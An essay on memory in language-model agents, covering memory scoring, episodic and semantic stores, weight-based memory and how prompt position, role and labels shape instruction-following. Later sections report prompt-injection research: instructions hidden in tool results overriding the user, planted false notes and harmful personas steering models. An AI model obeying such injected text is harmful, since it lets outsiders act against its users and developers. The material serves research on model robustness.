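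*Generative Agents* (2023) did supply a rule for choosing among memories. It describes 25 characters in a simulated town, each run by a language model. The software saves everything a character observes in a list called the memory stream, with the time of the event and the time when the character last retrieved it. To decide which memories to put in the context window, it scores each entry:

$$\text{score} = \alpha_{\text{rec}} \cdot \text{recency} + \alpha_{\text{imp}} \cdot \text{importance} + \alpha_{\text{rel}} \cdot \text{relevance}$$

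Recency is $0.995^h$, where $h$ is the number of in-game hours since the last retrieval. Importance is a rating from 1 to 10 that the model gives when the software creates the entry; tidying a room gets 2 and asking someone on a date gets 8. Relevance is the similarity between the embeddings of the entry and the current situation. The software rescales each quantity so that the lowest value in the store becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. All three weights $\alpha$ are 1, so the score is the sum of the three rescaled quantities.

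Suppose an assistant with this rule receives the request "Find me somewhere to eat tonight". Its log includes an entry from two days ago, "User said that shellfish once put them in hospital", with an importance of 9. Another entry, from two hours ago, reads "User asked for lunch places near the office" and has an importance of 2. Across the store, recency runs from about 0 to 1, importance from 1 to 10 and similarity from 0.10 to 0.70. The shellfish entry has a similarity of 0.40 and the lunch entry 0.52. After rescaling, the scores are:

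| Entry | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shellfish, two days ago | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.50 | 2.18 |
| Lunch, two hours ago | 0.99 | 0.11 | 0.70 | 1.80 |

If there is room for only one entry, the software retrieves the one about shellfish. A search by similarity alone would have chosen the one about lunch. But if eight days had passed since the last retrieval of the shellfish entry, its recency would be 0.38 and its score 1.77, so the software would retrieve the lunch entry instead. Each retrieval resets an entry's recency, so entries that the agent uses stay easy to retrieve, much as rehearsal helps people remember. However, the software can fail to retrieve an entry about a dangerous allergy because nobody has mentioned food for a week. According to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards*, most retrieval-based memory systems still use this scoring scheme.

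The characters also needed general conclusions about their experiences. Asked which acquaintance he would spend an hour with, a student named Klaus who had only raw observations picked Wolfgang, a dormitory neighbour he often passed but hardly knew. The researchers then added a step they called reflection. Two or three times a day, the model reviewed a character's 100 latest memories, generated questions about them and saved its conclusions with pointers to the supporting entries. Klaus's stream then included the conclusion that he was devoted to research, and he chose Maria, who shared that interest. Du reports that characters without reflection fell into repetitive behaviour within 48 simulated hours.

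### What separate stores have gained

Later systems store events and facts separately. In *Mem-α*, Wang and colleagues trained a small model to manage these two stores and a permanent summary. The small model was rewarded for issuing commands that worked, keeping the memory compact, and producing a final memory that let another model answer questions correctly. A judge model determined a further reward by checking, for example, that each episodic entry described an event and gave its time.

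The trained system in *Mem-α* averaged 0.642, on a scale from 0 to 1, across seven sets of tasks. A model that read the text directly in a 32,000-token window scored 0.588, and one that retrieved two chunks of the original text scored 0.567. On a separate benchmark with much longer texts, the trained system scored 0.592 and plain retrieval scored 0.502.

Most of this gain came from the training. The same model with the same stores but no training scored 0.389, well below plain retrieval. Wang and colleagues also credit the structure of the memory, because two systems that kept a single block of notes scored 0.236 and 0.111. But those systems used different models and kept under 1,000 tokens of notes on average, against 7,900 for *Mem-α*. When the researchers removed the reward for suitable entries, the score fell from 0.642 to 0.543. This suggests that writing proper events and facts helps,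 but the judge also rejected empty and malformed entries. A direct test would train the same model with one mixed store of the same size.

Dai, Deng and colleagues (2026) come closer to such a test in *RecMem*, whose design is based on complementary learning systems theory. Their system saves every exchange word for word in a log they call a subconscious store. A language model processes the exchanges only when a topic recurs, by default when a new exchange closely resembles at least five earlier ones. The model writes a dated summary for the episodic store, then rereads the original exchanges and adds details the summary missed to the semantic store.

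In their example, which uses a lower threshold, a user asks about a birthday cake, then about washing dark jeans, then about the cake again. The return to the cake triggers the processing. The episodic store receives a short account of the user planning an order for a sister named Mia, and the semantic store receives separate facts, including that Mia is allergic to peanuts. The exchange about the jeans stays in the log. Tulving and Markowitsch proposed the reverse order for people, with information reaching semantic memory first.

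Dai and colleagues tested *RecMem* on LoCoMo, a set of long conversations between two people, and on LongMemEval-S, in which users ask an assistant for help over many sessions. A judge model marked the answers. The figures below are percentages of correct answers with GPT-4.1-mini, a small model well behind today's best:

| System | LoCoMo (about 16,000 tokens per conversation) | LongMemEval-S (about 115,000 tokens) |
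|---|---|---|
| *RecMem* | 81.1 | 76.8 |
| Best other memory system tested | 68.8 | 74.4 |
| Whole history in the context window | 84.2 | 66.2 |

These results also bear on a rival view, discussed by Pink and colleagues, that a large enough context window will make episodic memory unnecessary. Giving the model the whole history worked best when the history was short, but worse than every memory system when it was long. Newer models can handle longer inputs, so the length at which memory systems do better has probably increased. *RecMem* also used far fewer tokens to build its memory than systems that process every exchange, up to 87% fewer on LoCoMo. Its largest lead on LongMemEval-S was on questions about the order and timing of events, where it scored 68.4 and the next best system scored 62.4. A store of dated events should help most with such questions.

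Dai and colleagues then removed one store at a time and repeated the LoCoMo test:

| Version of *RecMem* | Score |
|---|---|
| All three stores | 81.1 |
| Without the episodic summaries | 79.9 |
| Without the semantic facts | 70.6 |
| Without the log | 51.9 |

The result supports the position. The log fits Tulving's definition of episodic memory better than the summaries that Dai and colleagues call episodic, because it preserves single exchanges with their dates, and losing it did by far the most harm. The summaries contributed little when the agent answered questions. They were more useful earlier, when they helped the system choose which facts to extract. When the system extracted facts without consulting them, the score fell from 79.9 to 74.2.

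Removing the log lowers scores partly because the agent is designed to keep no other record of topics that don't recur. The scores also measure only overall performance, so they can't show whether removing different stores impaired different abilities.

*Evaluating Long-Term Memory for Long-Context Question Answering* (Terranova, Ross and Birch, 2025) reports separate results for different kinds of question. The researchers gave several models a retrieval system for LoCoMo, then added a store of the model's earlier attempts at questions, with the right answers and the model's comments on its mistakes. With this addition, GPT-4o mini's score on questions that combine several pieces of information rose from 31.8 to 40.7. On questions that the conversation does not answer, its score fell from 84.3 to 77.6, while a small Llama model's score rose from 14.3 to 71.8.

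A record of past attempts can therefore help with one kind of question and hurt performance on another, and the effect varies by model. Terranova and colleagues use "episodic" for the store of past attempts and "semantic" for the retrieved conversation, which most other engineers would call episodic. Both stores, like all those in *Mem-α* and *RecMem*, consist of text outside the model. These experiments give good reasons to keep a full log and some reason to keep facts beside it, but they don't compare the log with the model's weights.

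### What the position predicts

If the log is an agent's episodic memory and the weights hold its general knowledge, the log should supply content that is particular, dated and easy to revise, while the weights supply stable dispositions that show in every conversation, such as what the model knows about medicine or how readily it admits uncertainty. Removing the log should impair different abilities from removing the weights, just as amnesia and semantic dementia impair different abilities in people.

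The simple half of the test is to delete an agent's log. The agent should then be unable to say what a user asked for on Tuesday, but its command of French and its usual manner should stay the same. The other half is harder because the agent needs its weights to read the log, so crude damage to the weights would make both useless. A better method is to replace the model and keep the log, as companies do whenever they upgrade an assistant. The new agent should give the same account of past conversations but differ in its general knowledge and manner.

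The same reasoning gives predictions about goals, identity and manipulation:

| | If only the log changes | If only the weights change |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | The agent loses or gains particular assignments | The agent pursues any assignment more or less persistently |
| Identity | It gives a different account of its past in the same manner | It gives the same account of its past in a different manner |
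| Manipulation | A planted falsehood misleads it about particular matters until someone deletes the entry | A falsehood from training affects every user, and deleting log entries does not help |

Some results would count against the position. If a log full of rude exchanges made an agent rude to strangers in conversations about unrelated subjects, the log would be giving the agent a general disposition as well as a record of particular events. If a new model took on the old model's temperament after reading its log, the log would contain much of what the position attributes to the weights.

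## The case that a log is read rather than remembered

All these tests concern what an agent does with its log. A critic could accept every result and still deny that the agent remembers anything. The critic might compare the agent to a woman with severe amnesia who keeps a diary. On Tuesday she writes that she has promised to lend Anna a ladder. On Friday she reads the entry, recalls nothing of the promise, and takes Anna the ladder. She does what someone who remembered would have done, but she learned of the promise by reading, as anyone else with the diary could have. On this view, an agent is in her position every time its software fetches a log entry.

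### The argument in steps

1. On Tulving's definition from 1985 onwards, a memory is episodic only if recalling it brings autonoetic awareness, the sense of re-living the event.
2. This awareness comes from processes that act on a memory during retrieval, and the kind of content in the store does not produce it.
3. When an agent retrieves a log entry, the model receives a passage of text and processes it as it would a web page or a stranger's email.
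4. So nothing at retrieval turns the entry into a re-lived event. The agent learns about its past from the entry but does not remember it.

The claim about retrieval comes from Klein's (2013) *Making the case that episodic recollection is attributable to operations occurring at retrieval*. He points out that general knowledge can also include times, places and facts about oneself. A person can know that John Lennon was born in Liverpool on 9 October 1940 without remembering how they learned it. Stuss and Guzman described a patient, J.V., who lost his memory for most of his past life and then relearned parts of it from other people, including when and where things had happened. He said that the relearned events seemed like stories he had been told.

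Klein's main evidence is a man called R.B. After a car hit him while he was cycling, he could still recall scenes from his earlier life at will, but for months they did not feel like his own. He said that remembering a childhood day at the beach was "as if I was looking at a photo of someone else's vacation". Other people confirmed that the events had happened, and his memories from after the accident felt normal. The feeling of ownership returned to the older memories one at a time, in no order he could make out, until all of them felt like his own after about eight months. If the content of the memories stayed the same while the feeling went away and came back, the feeling was not part of the content.

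Klein concludes that the brain may have a single store whose contents are neither episodic nor semantic. A retrieved item becomes an episodic memory when four other capacities act on it: reflecting on one's own mental states, feeling that one causes them, feeling that one owns them, and thinking of time as one's own past and future. He admits that the evidence is scarce. R.B. might have inferred his past from facts he knew, and Klein prefers the single store partly because it is simpler. De Brigard warns that nobody seems to have published a careful clinical assessment of R.B., whose case first appeared in a philosophy article.

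If Klein is right, an agent's log doesn't become episodic memory by containing dates, places and speakers. But on this view nothing in a human brain is episodic while it is in storage either, so being inert text doesn't disqualify a log. The question is whether the agent, when producing an answer, processes a log entry in some way that it doesn't process other text.

Most agents process text from the log in the same way as any other text. The model computes $f_\theta(I, c, q)$ with the same weights whether $c$ came from the log, a web search or a file. In *Memorization and Knowledge Injection in Gated LLMs*, Pan, Hahami and colleagues (2025) reject text databases as a model of human long-term memory because they are more like an external environment that a person interacts with. However, two passages can go through the same operations and have very different effects. For example, an instruction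 from the user affects a model differently from an instruction in a quoted novel. A model could also have learned in training to treat text differently when the software presents it as the model's own past.

### Retrieval without retention

Natangelo (2025), in *The Narrative Continuity Test*, describes the memory features of current products as retrieval rather than retention, because replaying notes into the prompt changes nothing in the model. The test asks whether a system remains recognisably the same conversational partner across gaps in time. It has five parts:

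- **Situated memory:** the system keeps important facts, places them in time and recalls them when they matter.
- **Goal persistence:** it holds to its objectives until it completes or openly revises them.
- **Autonomous self-correction:** it notices its own errors, and its corrections last.
- **Stylistic and semantic stability:** it keeps its manner and its positions unless it has a reason to change them.
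- **Persona and role continuity:** it keeps its declared identity and the limits of its role.

Natangelo holds that continuity requires all five, and that bigger models and longer context windows will not supply them because the model would still keep no state between calls. The test is a conceptual framework with no set tasks or pass marks, so it cannot yet produce a score to confirm these claims.

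One example is a stored food allergy that never reaches the prompt when the user asks for help planning meals. In a second, invented example, the user's stored profile includes favism, an inherited condition in which certain drugs can destroy red blood cells. The user reports symptoms of a bladder infection, and the model suggests aspirin. When the user objects that aspirin is unsafe with favism, the model suggests nitrofurantoin, which carries the same warning.

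In these examples, the software fails to fetch a note or the model uses one poorly. Engineers can work on both faults, and the importance score in *Generative Agents* is one attempt. But even an agent that never forgot an allergy would still be replaying notes, and only that objection, not these faults, supports the comparison with a diary.

### Amnesia as a description of language models

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy helped popularize the comparison with amnesia. In a written version of the point, included in the newsletter Latent Space's annotated transcript of his AI Startup School keynote, Karpathy (2025) likens language models to "a coworker with Anterograde amnesia", a condition in which people cannot form new lasting memories. He wrote that models build up no expertise after training and have only the context window as short-term memory, and he cited the films *50 First Dates*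 and *Memento* to show what this does to relationships and to work. *Why We Need Continual Learning* (Aubakirova and Bornstein, 2026) also uses *Memento*, whose hero makes up for his missing memories with Polaroids and with notes tattooed on his body, which correspond to an agent's log.

In an experiment reported in *Redundancy-as-masking* (2026), a model had to name the day of the week, as a test of stable knowledge, and keep a running count of the experiments. When every session started afresh, it named the weekdays accurately, but the count did not advance. In persistent sessions, it counted from 1 to 20 over ten days without a mistake. The failure doesn't show that the model forgot the number, because if nothing carried the number over a reset, it had no way to continue the count. A patient with amnesia could also count to 20 if the last number were written on her wrist, so the later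 success doesn't show whether the model remembered the number or read it.

The comparison fails in one respect, because a patient with anterograde amnesia typically remembers a life before the injury, so she knows what remembering is like and can tell it from reading. Training gives a model other people's accounts of their experiences but no events of its own. Salehjahromi and colleagues say that language models lack "lived episodic memory", meaning memory of personally experienced events with their sensory, spatial, temporal and emotional context.

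Even K.C., who could not remember any event of his life, is an imperfect match for a language model. He had lived through those events, and he could still learn new facts through repetition, which a model with fixed weights cannot do. A model can also keep several novels' worth of text available word for word within a session, which is beyond any patient.

So "amnesia" is misleading if it implies that the model has lost something. But this doesn't show that the agent remembers. The woman with the diary can at least notice that she doesn't remember what an entry describes, while an agent has no remembered events to compare with its log.

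Rereading can also do more for a model than for a person. When the woman reads Tuesday's diary entry, it does not restore her state of mind from that day. But if the software returns Tuesday's whole conversation to the context window, word for word and under the same standing instructions, the same model recomputes the same internal states, apart from small numerical differences. Ordinary retrieval puts only a few passages into a new conversation, so the model's internal states differ.

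### Whether remembering requires a feeling

De Brigard rejects the requirement of autonoetic awareness, partly because psychologists have never settled what the term means. In 1985, Tulving said this awareness distinguishes remembering from imagining, but a few lines later he said people also need it to imagine their own future. A 1997 definition by Tulving and two colleagues mentions only a person's awareness of existing across time, not memory.

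He also doubts that the remember/know procedure measures it. He cites a 2020 study in which neither ordinary people nor psychologists outside memory research reserved "remember" for events and "know" for facts. Memory experts did, presumably because they had picked up the usage from Tulving's theory. In 2024, other researchers gave people the remember/know questions and several questionnaires about the same memories, then checked which answers varied together. "Remember" answers did not vary with reports of re-experiencing the event, though they should have.

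De Brigard argues that even if the term were sound, people can have episodic memory without the feeling. Besides J.V. and R.B., he points to people with aphantasia, who cannot form mental images. They report much less vivid and emotional memories than others, but their accuracy is nearly normal. If they were relying on semantic memory instead, psychologists would have little reason to separate the two, because they introduced episodic memory to explain how people recall single occurrences.

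He proposes to define episodic memory by the information it holds and the operations it performs, as Tulving did before 1985. On this definition, an artificial agent has episodic memory if its store holds the same kind of information and performs the same operations, and whether recall feels like anything is a separate question. In a 1983 list of differences between the two kinds of memory, Tulving himself rated semantic memory "excellent" for artificial intelligence and episodic memory "questionable".

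A log meets some of Tulving's early criteria for episodic memory but not others. He held that episodic memory records an experience directly. Someone who learns in a café that Caracas is the capital of Venezuela may keep a direct record of the café, but the fact about Caracas is not a record of any experience. By this standard, a word-for-word log is a direct record, unlike an extracted fact. But an ordinary log does not meet his criterion that retrieving an episodic memory leaves it open to change, because reading an entry does not change its wording.

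De Brigard raises a further difficulty by arguing that two memories can differ in content even when people report them in the same words. Klein, by contrast, sees no principled reason why episodic and semantic memories should differ in content. In De Brigard's sense, a motorcyclist can know his speed through the feel of the road and also know it as 70 miles per hour. J.V.'s relearned past may have felt like a set of stories because it lacked this kind of sensory and bodily detail. A diary also lacks it, as would a written log of what a robot saw. A text-only assistant loses much less because its model received only text, so a full transcript preserves everything except the model's internal states at the time.

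Some neuroscientists model human memory on the engineers' systems. *Hippocampo-neocortical interaction as compressive retrieval-augmented generation* (2026) uses a language model to simulate how the hippocampus and the cortex work together, with the hippocampus supplying stored episodes. The researchers then trained a small set of added weights on whole stories and tested whether the model could continue a story from its first line without the simulated hippocampus. A simulation cannot prove that brains work this way. But if they do, people also remember by fetching a record and generating an account from it, so the line between reading and remembering is less sharp than the diary example suggests.

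### Episodes stored in added weights

An agent can also keep episodes without storing them as text. Pan and colleagues gave a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, fifty short paragraphs one after another, each describing a single event, such as an invented character's trip to the Swiss Alps. For each paragraph $i$, the system saves an embedding $K_i$ and trains a separate adapter $A_iB_i$, while the original weights $W_0$ stay fixed. When a question $q$ arrives, the system compares the question's embedding with every $K_i$ and activates the adapters that match best:

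$$W = W_0 + \sum_i g_i(q)\,A_iB_i$$

The gate $g_i(q)$ is large when paragraph $i$ is relevant to the question and small otherwise. The model then answers without the paragraph in its context. The table shows results for the invented characters, along with scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge that checks whether the new training damaged what the model had learned before.

| Method | Questions about the events (% correct) | MMLU (% correct) |
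|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.1 | 62.6 |
| Retrieving the paragraphs as text | 82.6 | 62.6 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, one paragraph at a time | 12.6 | 55.7 |
| One adapter per event | 72.5 | 61.8 |
| One adapter per event, writing out the story before answering | 80.7 | 61.8 |

Separate adapters avoid most of the interference that ruins ordinary fine-tuning, but the system still partly depends on text. It did better when it first wrote out the story from its adapters and then answered by reading what it had written.

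The system falls short of episodic memory in other ways. It selects adapters by similarity, so it can miss an event just as a text search can. It trains on nine paraphrases of each paragraph, so it doesn't learn from a single exposure. One test used events that happened to invented characters and a similar one used news events from Wikipedia, so none of the events came from the model's own past.

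Stepanyants, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical mechanics of episodic memory in LLMs*, explain why an adapter can hold a story so cheaply. They study a simplified case in which an adapter changes one matrix near the end of the model, and the model has to reproduce a story by predicting each token from those before it. The score for a possible next token $n$ is

$$y_n = b_n + h_n \cdot x$$

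where $b_n$ is the score from the original model and $h_n \cdot x$ is the adapter's correction. The model reproduces the story if the right token gets the highest score at every position.

An adapter needs to correct only the places where the original model would go wrong. In the sentence "I went to the grocery store yesterday after work to buy oat milk", the original model already predicts some of the words correctly, but after "oat" it ranks "meal" first and "milk" second. If their scores were 10 and 9, the adapter would only have to raise "milk" by more than 1 relative to "meal". At best, an adapter uses about two and a half trainable parameters per token, and the original model's knowledge lets it store four to six times as much as it could alone. Among 104 news stories, the more predictable ones were also more robust to errors in recall.

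The comparison with a diary is weaker for memories stored in an adapter. Anyone can read a diary, and another model can read an agent's log, but an adapter consists of corrections to one particular network and is meaningless without it. According to *Learning to Remember*, memory in the weights is also the hardest kind to audit and delete, while text is the easiest.

The theory covers one episode at a time. When Stepanyants and colleagues sampled tokens more randomly, the model strayed from the story and produced incoherent text, which suggests that the adapter had disturbed its other abilities.

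*Fast-weight Product Key Memory* (2026) describes a memory stored in weights that change while the model reads. A gate between 0 and 1 sets how far the model relies on this new memory rather than on its trained weights, so the model does treat recent content differently at retrieval, as Klein's account would require. But when the researchers fed in a Wikipedia article on a company absent from the training data, the gate in a lower layer stayed high for almost every token. The memory in that layer was acting as a general buffer and did not pick out what was new. The complaint that an agent's memories are only text does not apply to these systems, but none of them shows any sign of autonoetic awareness, so the complaint that nobody re-lives the memories still applies.

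### Changing the label

If a log entry is just text to the model, the main clue that it describes the agent's own past is the label that the software puts on it, such as "From your earlier conversations". Call the label $\ell$. The model computes

$$\text{answer} = f_\theta(I, \ell, c, q)$$

and no term stands for where $c$ really came from. If the wording, the label and everything else in the window are the same, a genuine entry and a forged one must lead to the same distribution of answers. This follows from how the model works, and nobody needs an experiment to establish it.

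An experiment can show how much the label matters. The position predicts that any special treatment of the log, such as more trust in its statements or more effort to keep its promises, comes from the label and vanishes when the label changes. Suppose an entry records that the agent promised to send the user a report every Friday. An experimenter could compare it with a similar promise by a different assistant, and present each under both labels:

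| | Label: "Your earlier conversation" | Label: "A conversation found online" |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own promise | The agent sends the report | The agent does not feel bound by it |
| Another assistant's promise | The agent sends the report | The agent does not feel bound by it |

It would count against the position if the agent's own promise kept an advantage even when mislabelled. This could happen if a model recognises its own phrasing, which is one reason to test whether models can tell sources apart. To rule out differences in style, the experimenter could have the same model write both promises.

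Someone who regards the log as episodic memory could accept the prediction, because a functional definition doesn't specify how a store marks its contents as the agent's own. The prediction also doesn't apply to episodes stored in added weights, because the software puts no passage in the context window and so there is no label to change. If the agent treated such an episode as part of its own past, the cause would have to be in the weights or in how the system activates them.

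## The case that position in the prompt matters more than kind of memory

Besides labeling a log entry, the software chooses which message carries it and what text surrounds it. On a third view of agent memory, this placement largely determines what the agent does. Whether the entry records an event or states a general fact matters much less, because developers train models to give text in some positions more authority than others. Suppose a user once told an assistant, "Never pay an invoice without asking me." If the software copies this sentence into the standing instructions, the model receives it among the developer's own rules. If the assistant finds it by searching old chats, it arrives as a tool result, in the same kind of message as a web page.

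### How models learn to rank their instructions

A chat model receives its text as a series of messages, each with a role. The system message holds standing instructions, user messages hold requests, and tool messages hold the results of searches and other actions. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) proposed that when messages conflict, models should follow system messages over user messages, and user messages over tool results. It compared the models of the time to a computer that runs every program with full privileges, because an instruction hidden in a stranger's email could override the developer's rules.

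Developers teach models this ranking by training them on conversations with conflicting instructions and rewarding answers that follow the higher-ranked instruction. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* described a "chain of command" in which every instruction has an authority level. The 2024 ranking has no separate level for memories, so a log entry takes the rank of the message the software puts it in.

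*IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) measured how well 32 model configurations follow the ranking in 2,323 conflicts. In some, the user asked for something the system message had forbidden, such as a particular word. In the rest, the user set an ordinary task and a tool result contained an instruction to do something else. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the model followed the higher-ranked message.

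| Model | System over user | User over tool |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1 | 100.0 |
| GPT 5.4 | 98.3 | 97.2 |
| Grok 4.20 | 92.7 | 61.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 71.1 | 33.7 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 60.4 | 5.4 |
| Mean of all 32 | 84.6 | 69.6 |

So training can make the ranking very reliable, but in many models it hasn't. A detailed warning in the system message about instructions hidden in tool results raised the average rate at which models followed the user over the tool from 63.4% to 76.2%.

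### Rank, order and label

A system message has the system role, but it also comes first and reads like a policy, and most tests can't show which of these makes a model obey it. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) kept the wording of each instruction fixed and changed only how it reached the model. In one of their 1,080 scenarios, the operator's policy requires field names in one style, the user requests another, and a note saved from an earlier session specifies a third. A reply can follow at most one of these instructions, so a short program can identify which one the model followed. They collected nearly 1.9 million replies from 14 open-weight models.

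Order mattered a great deal. Models followed the first of two conflicting lines between 72% and 95% of the time, depending on the model, when both were in the same message, but only 23% to 63% of the time when they were in separate messages. The Qwen 3 models followed an operator's rule at the start of the system message in 6% to 17% of its conflicts with later messages, and the Qwen 3.5 models did so in 12% to 42%. Only OpenAI's two gpt-oss models usually followed the rule, at 63% and 76%, which is consistent with OpenAI having trained them on the hierarchy.

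Suppose the software adds a memory to the end of the system message, below a developer's rule that contradicts it. The model would probably follow the rule, because the memory comes second in the same message. If the memory were in a later message of its own, a Qwen model would probably follow the memory instead, although the hierarchy gives it less authority there. The user would seldom find out, because at most 3% of replies mentioned a conflict.

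The system role may even make models less likely to follow a rule. When the task was to call a tool or write a file, every model followed an early rule 6 to 49 points less often when it was in the system message (the developer message in gpt-oss) than when it was in a user message with the same label. The role may not be the cause, because the chat formats also put the tool definitions in the system message, next to the rule. No model showed the drop in formatting tasks, which involved no such tools.

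*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) suggests why a passage's position can outweigh its role. The paper measured how strongly a model's internal states represented a passage as system text. A correctly marked system prompt scored only 5% when inserted 100 tokens into the input, while unmarked text near the start scored far higher. *The Illusion of Role Separation* (2025) had already traced part of the problem to training. Models that seemed to have learned to tell system text from user text were partly relying on how close the text was to the beginning. Adding text before the key instruction weakened its effect much more than adding the same text after it.

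Labels can matter as much as order. Zhu, Li and Liu (2026), in *Discourse-Role Labels as Presentation-Time Variables for Context Use in Large Language Models*, put the same wrong answer in the same place before 500 multiple-choice questions and changed only the label in front of the answer. GPT-5.5 gave the wrong answer 95.6% of the time when the label was "Instruction:", 80.2% when it was "Reference:" and 11.4% when it was "Example:". This result is expected under the diary argument, which also gives the label a large role.

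The evidence therefore supports this view more strongly if "place" means everything about how the software delivers a passage than if it means only the official rank of the message. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) moved an identical block of 160 rules from the system prompt to the user's message. Compliance rose by 6.6 points in Claude Haiku, fell by 8.7 in Gemini Flash and did not measurably change in Claude Sonnet 5. A developer can't assume that either place will produce better compliance without testing the model in question.

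### The character an agent falls back on

The weights still matter in this account because they hold whatever the model has learned about ranking its messages, and they supply the character the agent falls back on when its context window doesn't give it another. A model trained only to predict text can play almost any character. Developers then train it further to play a helpful and harmless AI assistant.

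Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, located this character among the internal states of three open-weight models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They told each model to play 275 roles, from reviewer to ghost, and asked it 240 questions in each role. While a model answers, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. Lu and colleagues averaged the activations for each role, and did the same for answers that the model gave as itself. At a given layer, the assistant axis is the difference

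$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{assistant}} - \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\bar{h}_r$$

where $\bar{h}_{\text{assistant}}$ is the average for the default character, $\bar{h}_r$ is the average for role $r$, and $R$ is the number of roles the model fully played. How far an answer's activations point along $v$ indicates how much the model is acting as the default assistant.

The researchers could also change the character by adding or subtracting a multiple of $v$ while the model was running. When told to act as a debugger and asked its name, Qwen normally replied that it was Qwen. When the researchers pushed it away from the assistant end, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a developer with over a decade of experience. Adding the same direction to models before assistant training, when they had learned only to predict text, made them describe themselves more often as therapists or consultants. The assistant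 therefore seems to be built partly from helpful human characters in the training text.

Text in the context window can easily move a model away from this character. Prompts that assigned a harmful persona got harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same questions alone. Ordinary conversation can also cause a shift. Models stayed close to the assistant end while helping with code, but drifted away when users disclosed emotional distress or pressed them about their own nature. The latest user message predicted much of where the next answer would fall on the axis. Lu and colleagues conclude that training "only loosely tethers" a model to its default character.

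They tightened the tether by setting a minimum $\tau$ on the component along the axis. If $v$ has length 1, the correction to the activations $h$ is

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\, 0)$$

If the component $\langle h, v\rangle$ is 2 and the minimum is 5, the formula adds $3v$ to raise it to 5. If the component is already 6, nothing changes. Applying the formula to several layers at once cut harmful answers to the persona prompts by nearly 60% with no loss on tests of ability.

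*The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026) describes the same fallback in an agent named Paul, which began calling itself Claude after its software stopped resending its persona prompt. All this is consistent with the claim that the context window determines behavior and the weights supply whatever it leaves out. But Lu and colleagues did not test the same persona description in different messages, and the drift they measured depended on what users said. Their results are better evidence for the influence of the context window as a whole than for the influence of any position within it.

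### Where memory systems put what they retrieve

Designers of memory systems have not settled on where in the prompt to put memories. Letta's *Introduction to Stateful Agents*, the guide to a platform for agents with lasting memory, describes "memory blocks" that the software pins to the system prompt. Older messages leave the context window, and the agent has to search for them with a tool. *Agent Memory Distillation* (2026), which gives small models memories made by a larger one, puts a retrieved plan at the top of the system prompt. *The Personalization Trap* (2025) also puts information about the user in the system prompt.

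Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, puts memory in two other places. It delivers the user's file of standing instructions as a user message after the system prompt, and it opens its own detailed notes with file tools when it needs them. Anthropic's memory tool for developers returns stored files as tool results.

| Stored content | Where it reaches the model |
|---|---|
| Memory blocks in Letta | System prompt |
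| Older conversations in Letta | Tool result |
| Plans in *Agent Memory Distillation* | Top of the system prompt |
| The user's instruction file in Claude Code | User message |
| Files in Claude's memory tool | Tool result |

In Letta's design, general facts about the user usually sit in the system prompt, where the agent can always see them, while past conversations come back as tool results after the agent searches for them. Suppose an experiment found that such an agent relied more on the facts than on the conversations. The agent might trust semantic memory more than episodic memory, or it might favor the facts because of their position and because they are always in view, and the experiment could not separate these explanations.

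Comparing the log with the weights raises the same problem in a less obvious form, because trained knowledge has no place in the prompt at all. The experimenter has to choose a place $p$ for the log entry, and the measured gap depends on that choice:

$$g(p) = F_{\text{weights}} - F_{\text{log}}(p)$$

Here $F$ is the share of runs in which the agent acts on the content. Suppose an agent follows a trained rule in 80% of runs. It might follow the same rule from the log in 85% of runs when the software puts the entry in the system prompt, and in 60% when the entry arrives as a tool result. An experimenter who used the system prompt would find the log stronger than the weights by 5 percentage points, while one who used tool results would find it weaker by 20. Each finding would be correct for its own set-up, so a single figure for "log against weights" means little unless the experimenter holds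 the entry's position fixed or reports the gap for each position.

### What the position predicts

A direct test would write one piece of information in two ways and put each version in three places:

| | System prompt | User message | Tool result |
|---|---|---|---|
| As an event | "On 3 March, Dana asked for invoices as PDFs" | Same sentence | Same sentence |
| As a fact | "Dana wants invoices as PDFs" | Same sentence | Same sentence |

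If position in the prompt matters more than kind of memory, an agent's behavior should depend more on where a memory appears than on whether it records a fact or an event. This view would be hard to defend if agents reliably acted on the fact and ignored the event wherever the software put them.

Laddha and colleagues tested the columns, with a saved note as one of the competing sources, but all their lines were instructions and none described an event. An experiment in Ni's *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026) bears on another part of Tulving's distinction, whether the past is the agent's own. Ni used Qwen3.5-27B and questions it answers correctly only some of the time. After the model had answered correctly, a message that another participant favoured a wrong option made it err in 27.6% of cases. First showing the model its own earlier solution reduced this effect by 22.3 points,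 and presenting the same solution as another participant's work reduced it by 22.2.

That is good evidence that ownership adds little, though a difference of up to five points could have gone undetected. But the result supports the case for position less than it seems to, because the role of the message changed along with ownership, and that made no detectable difference either. The model's own solution appeared as its previous turn, while the other participant's appeared inside the user's message.

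### The objection from content

Models also respond to what a passage says and how plausible it is. Ni took questions that the same model otherwise gets wrong only 1% of the time and added a note naming a wrong answer, with or without a persuasive false argument. The figures are percentages of wrong answers:

| | End of system message | Start of user message | After the answer options |
|---|---|---|---|
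| Note alone | 10.9 | about 14 | 21.7 |
| Note with false argument | about 62 | 67.2 | 40.4 |

Moving the note from the system message to the user message, while keeping it before the question, changed errors by only 3 to 6 points. Moving it after the question had a larger effect, but in opposite directions for the two versions. Adding the argument raised errors by about 50 points in either position before the question, more than any move did. So the effect of a position depends on the text placed there.

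Other results support the same conclusion. Zhu and colleagues found that false hints had almost no effect on arithmetic problems, which the model had to work out for itself. McCauley and colleagues found that models resisted 94% of the time when tool results told them to close other customers' support tickets, but only 46% of the time when told to change language, even though both instructions came from the same low-ranked place.

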